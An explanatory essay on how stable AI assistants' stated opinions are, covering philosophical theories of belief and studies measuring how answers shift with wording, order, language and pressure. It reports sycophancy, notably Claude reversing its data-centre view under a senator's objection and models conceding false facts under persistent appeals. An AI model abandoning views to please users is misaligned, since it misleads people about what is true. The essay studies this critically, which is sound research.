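# How stable are AI assistants' stated opinions, and does instability show that they hold none?

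## What an assistant's stated opinion is, and why a change of answer matters

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude give opinions as well as information. When a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, or which of two novels is better, the assistant often begins its reply with "I think" or "I prefer". A stated opinion is a view on a question of fact, value or policy that an assistant presents as its own, or picks when a user makes it choose. A stated preference is the outcome or task that an assistant says it favours, or chooses, over one or more others. Both can change when a user rewords the question or objects to the answer. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system that changes its answers like this holds any opinions.

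Claude, Anthropic's assistant, changed its answer in a widely watched nine-minute video that US Senator Bernie Sanders published in March 2026 (on 19 March, according to IBTimes UK). Sanders asked it about a moratorium on AI data centres. Claude answered that a moratorium would buy time, but that "the more targeted approach might be stronger", by which it meant strict rules on data collection, explicit consent and a right to delete one's data. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to block those rules, so they were not going to happen soon. Claude replied, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and called a moratorium a pragmatic response.

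Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) treats the reversal as plain sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user seems to want rather than to the reasons. That may be right, but the exchange doesn't settle it. Sanders gave an argument that could change a thoughtful person's mind, since the second-best policy may become the best one available if nobody can pass the targeted rules. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other either, because the question had changed from "which is better?" to "which is better, given that one of them won't happen?" But Claude also accepted a claim about politics without examining it and disparaged its own earlier answer. Nobody outside Sanders's team knows what instructions Claude had received beforehand. Techdirt's writer then interviewed Claude too, after telling it that the article would mock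 the video, and Claude went along and criticised its own reversal.

To interpret the case properly, a reader would need to know what Claude answers when nobody objects, whether a bare "you're wrong" would have changed its answer, and whether it would have changed its answer as easily in the opposite direction. A single conversation can't show any of these.

### How one model gives two answers

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "To be or not to", after which the model might rate "be" highest. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Assistants usually pick by sampling, a weighted random draw in which a token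 with a probability of 60% comes up about six times in ten.

Suppose an assistant has written "I'd go with", and the model gives "waffles" a 60% chance of coming next and "eggs" 40%. If the same question is asked in many fresh conversations, about four answers in ten will favour eggs. Once "eggs" is part of the text, the reasons that follow will tend to support eggs, so the assistant can argue confidently for an answer that was picked almost at random. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that he asked ChatGPT 4.5 to choose between waffles and eggs in early 2025. It sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it.

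Training, as well as chance, shapes when an assistant gives a view. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but can't reliably hold a conversation. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant with a particular manner and set of rules. They train it on example conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours answers that raters judge helpful, honest and harmless. If raters like replies that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites earlier research that identifies this as the likely source of sycophancy.

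Post-training can also determine how much a model's own position shows in a given kind of reply, which researchers call the model's output policy. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3.8-27B was asked whether a small team should build on REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to request data from a server. When the researchers made the model choose, it picked REST. When a user who leaned towards GraphQL asked for an argument in its favour, the model gave a very good one. When the same user asked for help deciding, it argued for REST. Anyone who saw only those last two replies would conclude that the model had no view or had changed its mind.

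An assistant's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once it is in use. What a user writes affects later answers in the same conversation because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. The next conversation starts without that text, unless the product saves notes and inserts them. So Claude did not have a new view on data centres after the Sanders interview, and a user who opened a new chat that evening would have been using the same model, with the same leanings.

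### Facts, policy, morals and taste

The subject of the opinion matters. On a settled fact, such as the capital of France, the training text overwhelmingly supports one answer, and an observer can check it. On contested policy, such as the data-centre moratorium, informed people disagree, and a developer may have trained the assistant to avoid a verdict. Moral questions also divide people, though some have answers that nearly everyone accepts. On a matter of taste, such as waffles, the assistant has never tried the food, and it isn't obvious what would make one answer more its own than another.

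Stability varies with the question. Schwitzgebel, who found unstable answers about waffles, reports excellent stability on widely shared knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Moore and others in which models were reasonably consistent across rewordings, translations and formats on simple factual topics, and less so on controversial ones. Models also respond differently to different kinds of contested questions. Pradhan and colleagues tested six models on 220 such questions and found that all six pushed their own view hardest on moral dilemmas and stayed most neutral on public policy. Stability varies even within politics. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), a model from the French company Mistral kept its answers on pornography, questioning authority and religious teaching in schools when given opposing arguments, but flipped on other questions,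 meaning that it changed sides rather than giving a weaker answer or refusing.

A model whose answer withstands one sort of change may not withstand another. It may name Madrid as Spain's capital however the question is worded, yet give up that answer when a user persistently appeals to friendship. Sokol and colleagues pressed models to abandon facts as secure as 2 + 2 = 4, using such appeals and general doubts about knowledge but no evidence against the fact itself. Some models first corrected the user but later agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some newer models held out for longer. The published examples are selected conversations, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

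### Three theories of belief

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude we have when we regard something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025, *Belief*). A belief needs no deep reflection, and one example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what a person or a machine must be like to have that attitude. Three theories matter for assistants.

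**Interpretationism** is the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it is the best way to explain its behaviour as rational. If a woman takes an umbrella out on a dry morning, the sensible explanation is that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. On this theory, nothing further about her brain has to be true for her to have that belief and desire, as long as explanations of this kind keep working for her behaviour.

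**Dispositionalism** is the theory that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were true. Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will call them hideous if asked, refuse to wear them, and think a little less of a friend's taste if the friend wears them. These dispositions hold only when all else is equal, so someone who keeps quiet to spare the friend's feelings still has the belief.

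**Representationalism** is the theory that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. On this theory, a man who believes that his spare key is under the flowerpot has an internal state that represents the key as being there and causes him to look there when he locks himself out.

All three leave room for lapses. Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief also involves conscious experience, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out to be false. He proposes the term "belief*" for a system that has the right pattern of behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Most tests of assistants concern belief* rather than full belief.

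### The argument from instability

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider several reasons to doubt that language models have beliefs and desires, and they call instability "potentially the most serious threat". Spelled out for belief, the argument runs:

1. To believe something, a system must show a stable pattern of answers and conduct that fits it.
2. AI assistants show no such pattern, since small changes in how people ask are enough to change what they answer.
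3. Therefore AI assistants have no beliefs.

For preference it runs in parallel:

1. To prefer one thing to another, a system must favour it stably, both in what it reports and in what it chooses.
2. AI assistants do not favour anything stably, since their reports and choices shift with the way people present the options.
3. Therefore AI assistants have no preferences.

The two arguments are more closely related than they look. Wilder, in an essay on the psychology of language models, points to Savage's theorem, a classic result in decision theory. It shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities can then count as the agent's beliefs. If beliefs are identified in this way, an agent with sufficiently chaotic preferences would have no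 beliefs.

Something like the demand for stability must be right. Wilder imagines an agent whose response in one situation tells an observer nothing about its response in any other, and it's hard to see what ascribing a belief to such an agent would add. The trouble is in saying how much stability is enough. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has a strict answer, which Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, adapt to AI. A belief P counts as stable only if

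Pr(P | x) > t for every other proposition x that the agent does not disbelieve,

where Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x and t is the threshold for belief. Suppose a model is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Taken singly, the two beliefs look equally strong. The Oslo belief is the fragile one, because the model has not ruled out something that conflicts with it.

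This test allows no failures, so Dies and colleagues replace it with a score, which is the share of those other propositions under which P stays above the threshold. They estimated the scores from the internal activity of 12 models. The typical model averaged 0.88 on the locations of cities, 0.74 on the definitions of words and 0.71 on the uses of medicines. If stability comes in degrees, then perhaps belief does too, and anyone who infers "no belief" from "not perfectly stable" has to defend a cut-off.

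It is just as unclear which changes a belief should survive, though it shouldn't survive all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a state which cannot change in response to evidence isn't a belief, because believers ought to revise their beliefs when they meet strong counter-evidence, and nobody is obliged to do what they can't. On this argument, an assistant's stated opinions wouldn't be beliefs if they could never change. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* require relative stability "unless new evidence" against the claim comes in. Preferences can also reasonably vary with circumstances, as when a person wants coffee at breakfast and tea at night.

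Wilder asks whether the believer that holds an assistant's opinions is the model alone, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with a whole conversation behind it. Opposite answers in two conversations are evidence of instability if the same believer gave both, but much less clearly so if each conversation has a different believer.

The claim that assistants lack a stable pattern is also open to dispute. It depends on how much and how often their answers change, which one striking transcript can't establish. Changing answers about waffles are also no evidence that an assistant will change its answers about Paris, so the argument can at most rule out beliefs one topic at a time. And an answer can change without the view changing. Millière and Buckner cite the distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence. A poor performance may have causes unrelated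 to the ability being tested. Likewise, an assistant may keep one position throughout while its output policy shows that position in one kind of reply and hides it in another, which is how Pradhan and colleagues interpret the REST and GraphQL replies. Researchers have to test whether there is such a steady position, rather than assume it to defend the assistant.

Those who study the question vary five things:

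- **Wording:** they put the same question in other words, or in another language.
- **Order:** they list the same options in a different sequence.
- **Framing:** they change the situation around the question, for example from a debate exercise to a request for advice.
- **Pressure:** they object to the answer, or insist, without giving any reason.
- **Argument:** they offer evidence or reasons against the answer.

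What a change of answer means depends on what prompted it. A change prompted by reordering the options is hard to defend, because their order has no bearing on which is right. Giving up a view under pressure that supplies no evidence against it is capitulation. A change in response to a good argument may be a warranted revision, meaning one in proportion to the new evidence or reasoning, and in that case keeping the old answer would be a mistake. Sanders applied pressure and argument at the same time, and we can't tell from the video which of them changed Claude's answer.

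## Finding out what the assistant says before anything is changed

The Sanders interview can't show how often Claude backs a moratorium on data centres when nobody objects. If Claude does so in one conversation out of three, a later answer in favour of a moratorium wouldn't be very surprising. An observer needs a baseline answer, which is the distribution of answers the assistant gives when asked one fixed question repeatedly, in fresh conversations, before the observer varies anything.

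Each answer has to come from a fresh conversation because earlier replies shape later ones, so ten answers from a single conversation are not ten independent samples. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, also has to stay fixed. At a temperature of 1, software draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigns, and at 0 it takes the most likely token every time. An assistant that leans 60 to 40 towards waffles will split its answers at 1 but may answer "waffles" every time at 0, which hides how weak the lean is. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the same political questionnaire. Eight did not report such settings, and six of those had very likely asked each question only once at a temperature above 0.

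Even a question with no added context can influence the answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a result from a single prompt reflects both the model's own disposition and its accommodation to whoever seems to be asking. A baseline answer is therefore specific to its prompt and doesn't show the model's view with all outside influence removed.

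### Refusals and neutral answers

Some of the repeated answers will take no side. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) asked six AI systems whether abortion should be legal. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves, GPT-5.5 declined to give its own view in 2% of its answers, while the other five, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, declined in 98% to 100%. Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, since describing two positions isn't the same as holding a moderate one. A reply that presents "both sides have real merit" as the assistant's own view counts as a position.

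Researchers can lose information about refusals in several ways. If they score refusals at the midpoint of a scale, an assistant that never answers looks like a centrist. If they drop the models that refuse, they may keep only those most willing to answer, as *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) warns. In that study, Claude 3 Haiku refused to estimate Kamala Harris's favourability but not Donald Trump's, so the refusals were themselves a result. Repeating the question can also hide refusals. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted refused prompts up to five more times and excluded only those that failed on all six attempts, though it reported first-attempt refusal rates separately. With this procedure, an assistant that refuses half the time would have a recorded opinion on 98% of questions.

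Refusal rates also depend on the request and on what counts as refusing. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, classified only 0.9% of 146,350 outputs as refusals. But it tested requests for writing help and labeled neutral replies separately, so its figure doesn't conflict with Timoneda's.

### Forced choice and open answers

In a forced choice, the assistant must pick one of the listed answers. The results are easy to count, and they show which answer an assistant picks when it can't abstain. However, they include answers from assistants that would otherwise have taken no side.

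Röttger and colleagues tested how forcing a model to choose an answer affects its responses. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies had used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one answer.

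The researchers gave the propositions and options to ten models at a temperature of zero, at first without any instruction to choose. Three of the four GPT models, and a smaller model called Zephyr, never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model, from Mistral, failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. Yet 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only six refused to answer, so some replies disclaimed any opinion and still argued for one.

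Four increasingly forceful instructions came next. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the harshest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under the same instructions, GPT-4 still hardly ever chose an answer, while GPT-3.5 mostly did. Llama 2 complied until the instructions included threats.

For the last comparison, the researchers removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. They used ten wordings in each format and compared the majority answers. GPT-3.5 went from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and the Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any of them.

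Because the shift runs entirely one way, it looks more like a habit tied to the format than random wavering. The models may tend to agree with questionnaire items, or to object to them in essays. Asking for a blog post also changed the situation as well as the format, and the prompt still demanded a clear stance. The comparison shows that a questionnaire answer is a poor guide to what these models would write in an essay, but it can't show which of the two, if either, was the model's view. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, limited to the setting tested.

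Those models are now old, and newer ones behave differently when forced to answer. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, told nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums with a single word. Six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, voted on every one, and two others missed only one or two. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test.

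The newer models' answers still depended on which test they were given. On a Swiss policy questionnaire, the eight models that also voted on the referendums agreed with the left-wing SP four percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte. In their referendum votes, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the SP. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a link. Part of the difference may be due to the questionnaire offering four answers and the ballot only two.

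Evidence from open answers is more reassuring about the broad direction of the models' opinions. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models included, which they put first and which they developed at length. All eight leaned libertarian-left on each measure, as earlier questionnaires had found, but the size of the lean varied between measures. An average like this can stay the same while the answers to individual questions change, so this finding doesn't overturn the earlier result.

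Researchers can also add neutral options to the listed answers. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral. A forced choice would have recorded a preference each time. A neutral answer may reflect a considered view, real indifference, or a safe reply that post-training has rewarded. Some models also reach no verdict when they give advice, even if they pick a side when forced. It makes sense to run both formats and report them separately, because a forced choice shows which way the assistant leans, while neutral options show whether it states that preference when it doesn't have to.

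Open-ended prompts can also yield a distribution of responses. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 3,916 templates for writing requests with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, for a total of about 2.49 million prompts. It defines an issue bias as a consistent tendency to express one stance, so a single slanted essay wouldn't count.

### Measuring a lean and its consistency

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for turning repeated answers into numbers. The researchers wrote 1,367 moral dilemmas with the help of language models, each with two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity dilemmas, one action is clearly better, as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or run them over. In the 680 high-ambiguity dilemmas, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child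 to help her die.

Their basic measure is the action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses action *a* in dilemma *x*:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every reply s that amounts to choosing a.

Nobody can list every such reply, so the researchers estimated the probability by sampling at a temperature of 1, with a fresh context for each question. They put each dilemma in six forms, made from three question templates and two orders of the options. If M is the number of replies sampled for a form z, then

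p̂(a | z) = (replies that choose a) / M.

Averaging this over the six forms gives the marginal action likelihood, written p̄(a) here. Uncertainty is the entropy of the choice:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

With two actions, H is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly. An 80–20 split gives about 0.72. Two further measures separate a model that wavers from one that the form of the question pushes around:

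Average uncertainty = the mean of H(p_z) over the forms

Consistency = 1 − the mean of KL(p_z ‖ p̄) over the forms

Here p_z is the distribution of choices under form z, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)] measures how far one distribution is from another. It follows from these definitions that

H(p̄) = average uncertainty + (1 − consistency).

Suppose one model splits evenly between two actions under every question form, while another always picks the first action under three forms and the second under the other three. Both split 50–50 overall, with an entropy of 1. The first model has an average uncertainty of 1 and a consistency of 1. The second scores 0 on both, because it is certain under each form but its choice depends entirely on which form is used.

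Scherrer and colleagues ran the survey on 28 models. In the clear dilemmas, most models strongly favoured the commonsense action, though some of the smallest didn't. Three small OpenAI models were certain but inconsistent. In the ambiguous dilemmas, most models were uncertain, but several of the larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, averaged an entropy of about 0.7, so they usually leaned clearly one way. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also had similar leanings, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four preferred to refuse the dying mother's request. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences instilled these leanings, though the survey couldn't test that.

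*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) later reused the dilemmas and found the same divide. Models mostly matched common sense on the clear cases, but their answers were markedly less consistent across question types on the ambiguous ones.

The survey's treatment of refusals is a weakness. When a model refused, Scherrer and colleagues told it not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions. They left invalid replies out of the calculation. If a model gave no valid reply to a question form, they entered 0.5, so total refusal looks the same as an even split on that form.

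### Six answers out of ten

Suppose an assistant picks A in six of ten fresh conversations. The natural reading is that it leans towards A. A 95% confidence interval shows how little the ten answers establish. With p̂ for the observed share, n for the number of samples and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If the assistant chooses A in 6 of 10 answers, the confidence interval for how often it chooses A runs from 31% to 83%. It might choose A four times out of five, choose B two times out of three, or choose at random. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time.

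Suppose the assistant's true rate of choosing A is 60% and never changes. If a researcher asks once, raises an objection that has no effect, and asks again, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even in a second batch of ten answers, B will win a majority about one time in six. Either result could be mistaken for a change of opinion.

More samples narrow the confidence interval, but slowly. If the assistant picks one option in 30 of 50 samples, the interval is 46% to 72%, which still includes an even split. At 60 of 100, it is 50.2% to 69.1%, which barely excludes an even split. Even a reliable 60% doesn't show that the assistant holds a view, because a slight preference for whichever option comes first could also produce it.

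Scherrer and colleagues sampled only five replies per form for the clear dilemmas and ten for the ambiguous ones. Pooling the six forms gives a usable 30 or 60 replies per dilemma, but comparisons between forms are unreliable. With five replies per form, a model that chose at random would score about 0.86 for consistency on average, although its true consistency is 1.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits in terms of repeated samples. A model has a trait consistently only to the extent that its score varies little from sample to sample. This prevents a model that answers at random from being credited with an opinion by chance.

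### The programming interface and the chat product

Most researchers query a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions automatically. But most users use it in a chat product, where the developer may add hidden instructions, filters, saved notes or a system that passes sensitive conversations to another model.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 were each given the same 14 opening messages through each route. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania. Two research assistants graded each reply for how often and how strongly it showed behaviours such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion.

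ChatGPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviours through the API and 7.4 in the chat product, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.3. ChatGPT-5 scored 2.0 and 2.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Sycophancy, the behaviour most likely to change a stated opinion, barely differed between the API and the chat product for either model. The study didn't measure stated opinions, so its results are a reason to check the chat product but don't show how much opinions would differ there.

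Its results over time are more worrying for anyone looking for flips. In August 2025, the ChatGPT-5 API showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour on these prompts. In October, the API had the same name but the ratio was roughly reversed. A researcher who collects a baseline in one month and applies pressure in another may be comparing two different models. Using dated versions, where a developer offers them, reduces that risk.

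### Letting another model read the answers

Researchers have to classify open answers, and when there are thousands of them, they usually use another language model to do it. This can work very well for simple labels. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 mark replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels on 99% of one model's replies and 100% of the other's.

Finer judgements are harder. Timoneda used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed on 93.9% of classifications and whose stance scores correlated at 0.92. Their correlation with a human coder was lower, at 0.74. Two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Timoneda also left out the answers on which the judges disagreed, which may have removed the most ambiguous replies, though the main results held with either judge's scores alone. Human graders are also an imperfect standard.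 In the ChatGPT comparison, each research assistant agreed more with the GPT-5 judge than with the other research assistant.

Labelling errors can look like instability. If a judge choosing between two labels mislabels 5% of answers at random, about one in ten of the pairs in which the assistant took the same side both times will look like a flip. The easiest safeguard is for a person to read the pairs the judge labelled differently, without knowing which reply came first.

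## Rewording, reordering and translating the question

Once researchers know how an assistant usually answers a question, they can change how they ask it. Some changes don't affect the question's substance, so an assistant with a settled view should still express that view. For example, researchers might ask an assistant to respond to the statement "The city should ban cars from its centre", with the options "(A) agree" and "(B) disagree".

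| Change | Example | What a settled view requires |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The city ought to keep cars out of its centre" | The same answer |
| Explicit negation | "The city should not ban cars from its centre" | The opposite answer |
| Swapped options | "(A) disagree", "(B) agree" | The same view, so the other letter |
| Changed labels | "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B" | The same view |
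| Translation | The same statement in French | The same answer |

An assistant that agreed with every statement would pass the paraphrase test but fail the negation test, because it would agree both that the city should ban cars and that it shouldn't.

### The 2024 studies

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) used most of these changes. They collected 239 policy statements from websites in seven European countries that help voters find a matching party. They tested each statement alongside three paraphrases, a negation with "not", and an opposite that avoided "not" and changed as few words as possible. They also varied the instructions, swapped the order of the answers, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. They drew conclusions about a model's politics only from statements on which it passed every test.

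The models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones were more reliable. On the statements that passed the tests, the larger models favoured environmental protection and a bigger welfare state, but also law and order. They had no consistent position on migration or foreign policy.

In the same year, Haller, Vamvas and Jäger's *Yes, no, maybe?* tested models on reworded Political Compass statements. Some rewordings caused large swings and even reversed a model's answer, according to the summary in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026). The wording of the request for an opinion also matters. On the economic scale, where negative scores are left-wing, Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 when they asked how it "perceives" the statements and −3.2 when they told it to state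 its opinion. A subset of the statements produced most of the change.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable verdict, using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages. They didn't count flips. For multiple-choice questions, they read off the probability that a model gave each answer and measured how far apart two such distributions were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

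D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For larger sets of questions, the measure is the average divergence of each distribution from a central one. Its maximum is about 0.46 when there are two possible answers.

Sokol and colleagues cite this study for its finding that models are less consistent on controversial topics. It also found that large models were about as consistent as the human participants. Llama 3's inconsistency score across related questions was about 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. The related questions weren't paraphrases, so some of that 0.4 may reflect a coherent position, such as thinking euthanasia is morally acceptable but opposing its legalisation.

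Models with only pretraining were generally more consistent than the chat models built from them, and their consistency was about the same on every topic. This may not mean that they hold firmer views, because this measure, like the consistency score of Scherrer and colleagues, gives a perfect score to a model that splits its answers evenly on every question.

### Steady answers, moving scores

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) report results that look stable on one measure and unstable on another. They gave the 62 Political Compass statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. They presented each statement in a new conversation, with four possible answers, and ran the whole questionnaire four times at a temperature of 0.5. To paraphrase the statements,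 they used software to translate them into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements.

The answers to individual statements barely moved. With the five models pooled, average answers to the official and paraphrased versions had a correlation of 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French, where 1 is a perfect linear match. For single models, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, and GPT-3.5 had the lowest in each language. Yet in English, the economic scores of four models moved to the right by 0.906 to 2.469 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

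Both can be true because a correlation ignores a shift that all the answers share. If every answer moved by the same amount, the correlation would stay at exactly 1. The economic score, by contrast, is built from a total:

economic score = (sum of the contributions of 18 statements) / 8 + 0.38.

If each of the 18 contributions rises by half a point, the economic score rises by 18 × 0.5 / 8, or 1.125 points. Small changes in the same political direction add up, while changes in opposite directions cancel out. The other 44 statements don't affect the economic score, but they count towards the correlation.

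By a rough calculation, only a few answers need to change to produce shifts of this size. The final scale's 20-point range corresponds to 160 points in the sum, or about nine per statement and three for each step between neighbouring answers. A shift of 2.469 therefore takes about seven one-step changes, such as from "disagree" to "agree", if they all move the score to the right. A shift of 0.906 takes two or three. If a model's 62 answers have a standard deviation of one step, and the changes are unrelated to the original answers, seven such changes lower the correlation between the original and new answers only to about 0.95.

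The shifts are small compared with the whole scale but large compared with the differences between models. On the official English questionnaire, the five economic scores all lay between −6.28 and −4.87. A shift of 2.469 is larger than that range, though it wouldn't move any model past the centre. So the finding that these models lean left economically is fairly safe, but a claim that one is further left than another may depend on the wording.

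The researchers collected the two sets of English answers in separate sessions, so it's unclear how much of the movement comes from wording, and they don't attribute it to wording alone. Still, all four models moved in the same direction. Random variation would be more likely to move them in different directions, so translating the statements into German and back may have changed what some of them meant.

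### Asking in another language

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that changing the language also changed the scores, although all five models stayed on the economic left in all three languages. GPT-3.5 went from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French, while GPT-5.2 moved further left, from −5.71 to −7.43. Qwen-2.5's score hardly changed. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, but some of those models were almost tied.

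A translation can change the question, so the researchers compared the official translations with machine translations. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements were worded differently. With the official translations, 13 of the shifts between languages were robust, meaning that they didn't depend on a handful of statements. Twelve of these kept their direction and stayed robust with the machine translations, so poor official translations are unlikely to be the main cause of the shifts.

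But the shifts between languages also depend on the wording and the test, so they don't show that a model has a fixed set of opinions for each language. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English on the official questionnaires, but the difference disappeared when the questions were paraphrased in both languages. On another political test, the scores still varied with language, but not for the same models or always in the same direction.

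Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber, Ceron and Padó in which translation had almost no effect on models' answers to voting-advice statements across five Western European languages. The study used only the six of 15 models that had already passed robustness checks, so it may show that models whose answers stay stable when a question is reworded also give stable answers when it is translated.

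Disputes between countries produce much larger differences. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked about seven issues in the languages of both sides, and in 36.7% of cases the model's stance reversed between the two languages. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's claim in Turkish. The researchers suggest that text in each language mostly supports that country's position, but they didn't test this. A user who asked only in Greek could see the same opinion every time.

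### Changing one feature of the wording

Most paraphrases change several things at once. Huang and colleagues tested particular grammatical changes separately, using the 239 voting-advice statements. Two types of rewrite, negations and opposites, reversed the meaning. Of the four meant to preserve it, one switched between active and passive, two moved the emphasis ("It is a certificate that…", "What they should request is…"), and one replaced a verb with a longer phrase, such as "make a request for" instead of "request". Four small open models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The researchers sampled 30 ratings for each version.

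The researchers counted a flip only when a model clearly took a side on both versions and the two positions were inconsistent. Depending on the rewrite, the smaller Gemma model flipped on 3.5% to 27.0% of such pairs and the larger one on 0% to 19.0%. The Qwen models flipped on up to 23.0% and 14.3%. Negations and opposites caused the most flips. When the researchers combined negation with the "What…is" form, the smaller Qwen model flipped on 48.3% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

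Huang and colleagues also separated the effects of subject, wording and chance, and found that for the smaller Gemma model, subject affected ratings most and chance least. Switching to a different statement typically changed a rating by more than two points, a rewrite meant to preserve meaning changed it by 0.63 to 1.23, and resampling the same prompt changed it by 0.24 to 0.42. Each typical difference is √(2V), where V is the variance in ratings due to that source.

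Next, the researchers used activation patching to trace the shifts inside the models. They ran a model on the original statement and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on the rewritten statement, replaced part of the new activity with the saved activity, and checked whether the original rating returned. This worked best when they replaced the full output of a middle or late layer at the last position before the answer.

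The final layer's output at that position determines the rating, so replacing it must restore the original. The more informative findings are that replacing the output of middle layers also worked, and that rewrites with quite different grammar gave similar results. The experiment shows which places carry the changed answer, but not where the change starts or whether the model has an underlying opinion that the rewording obscures.

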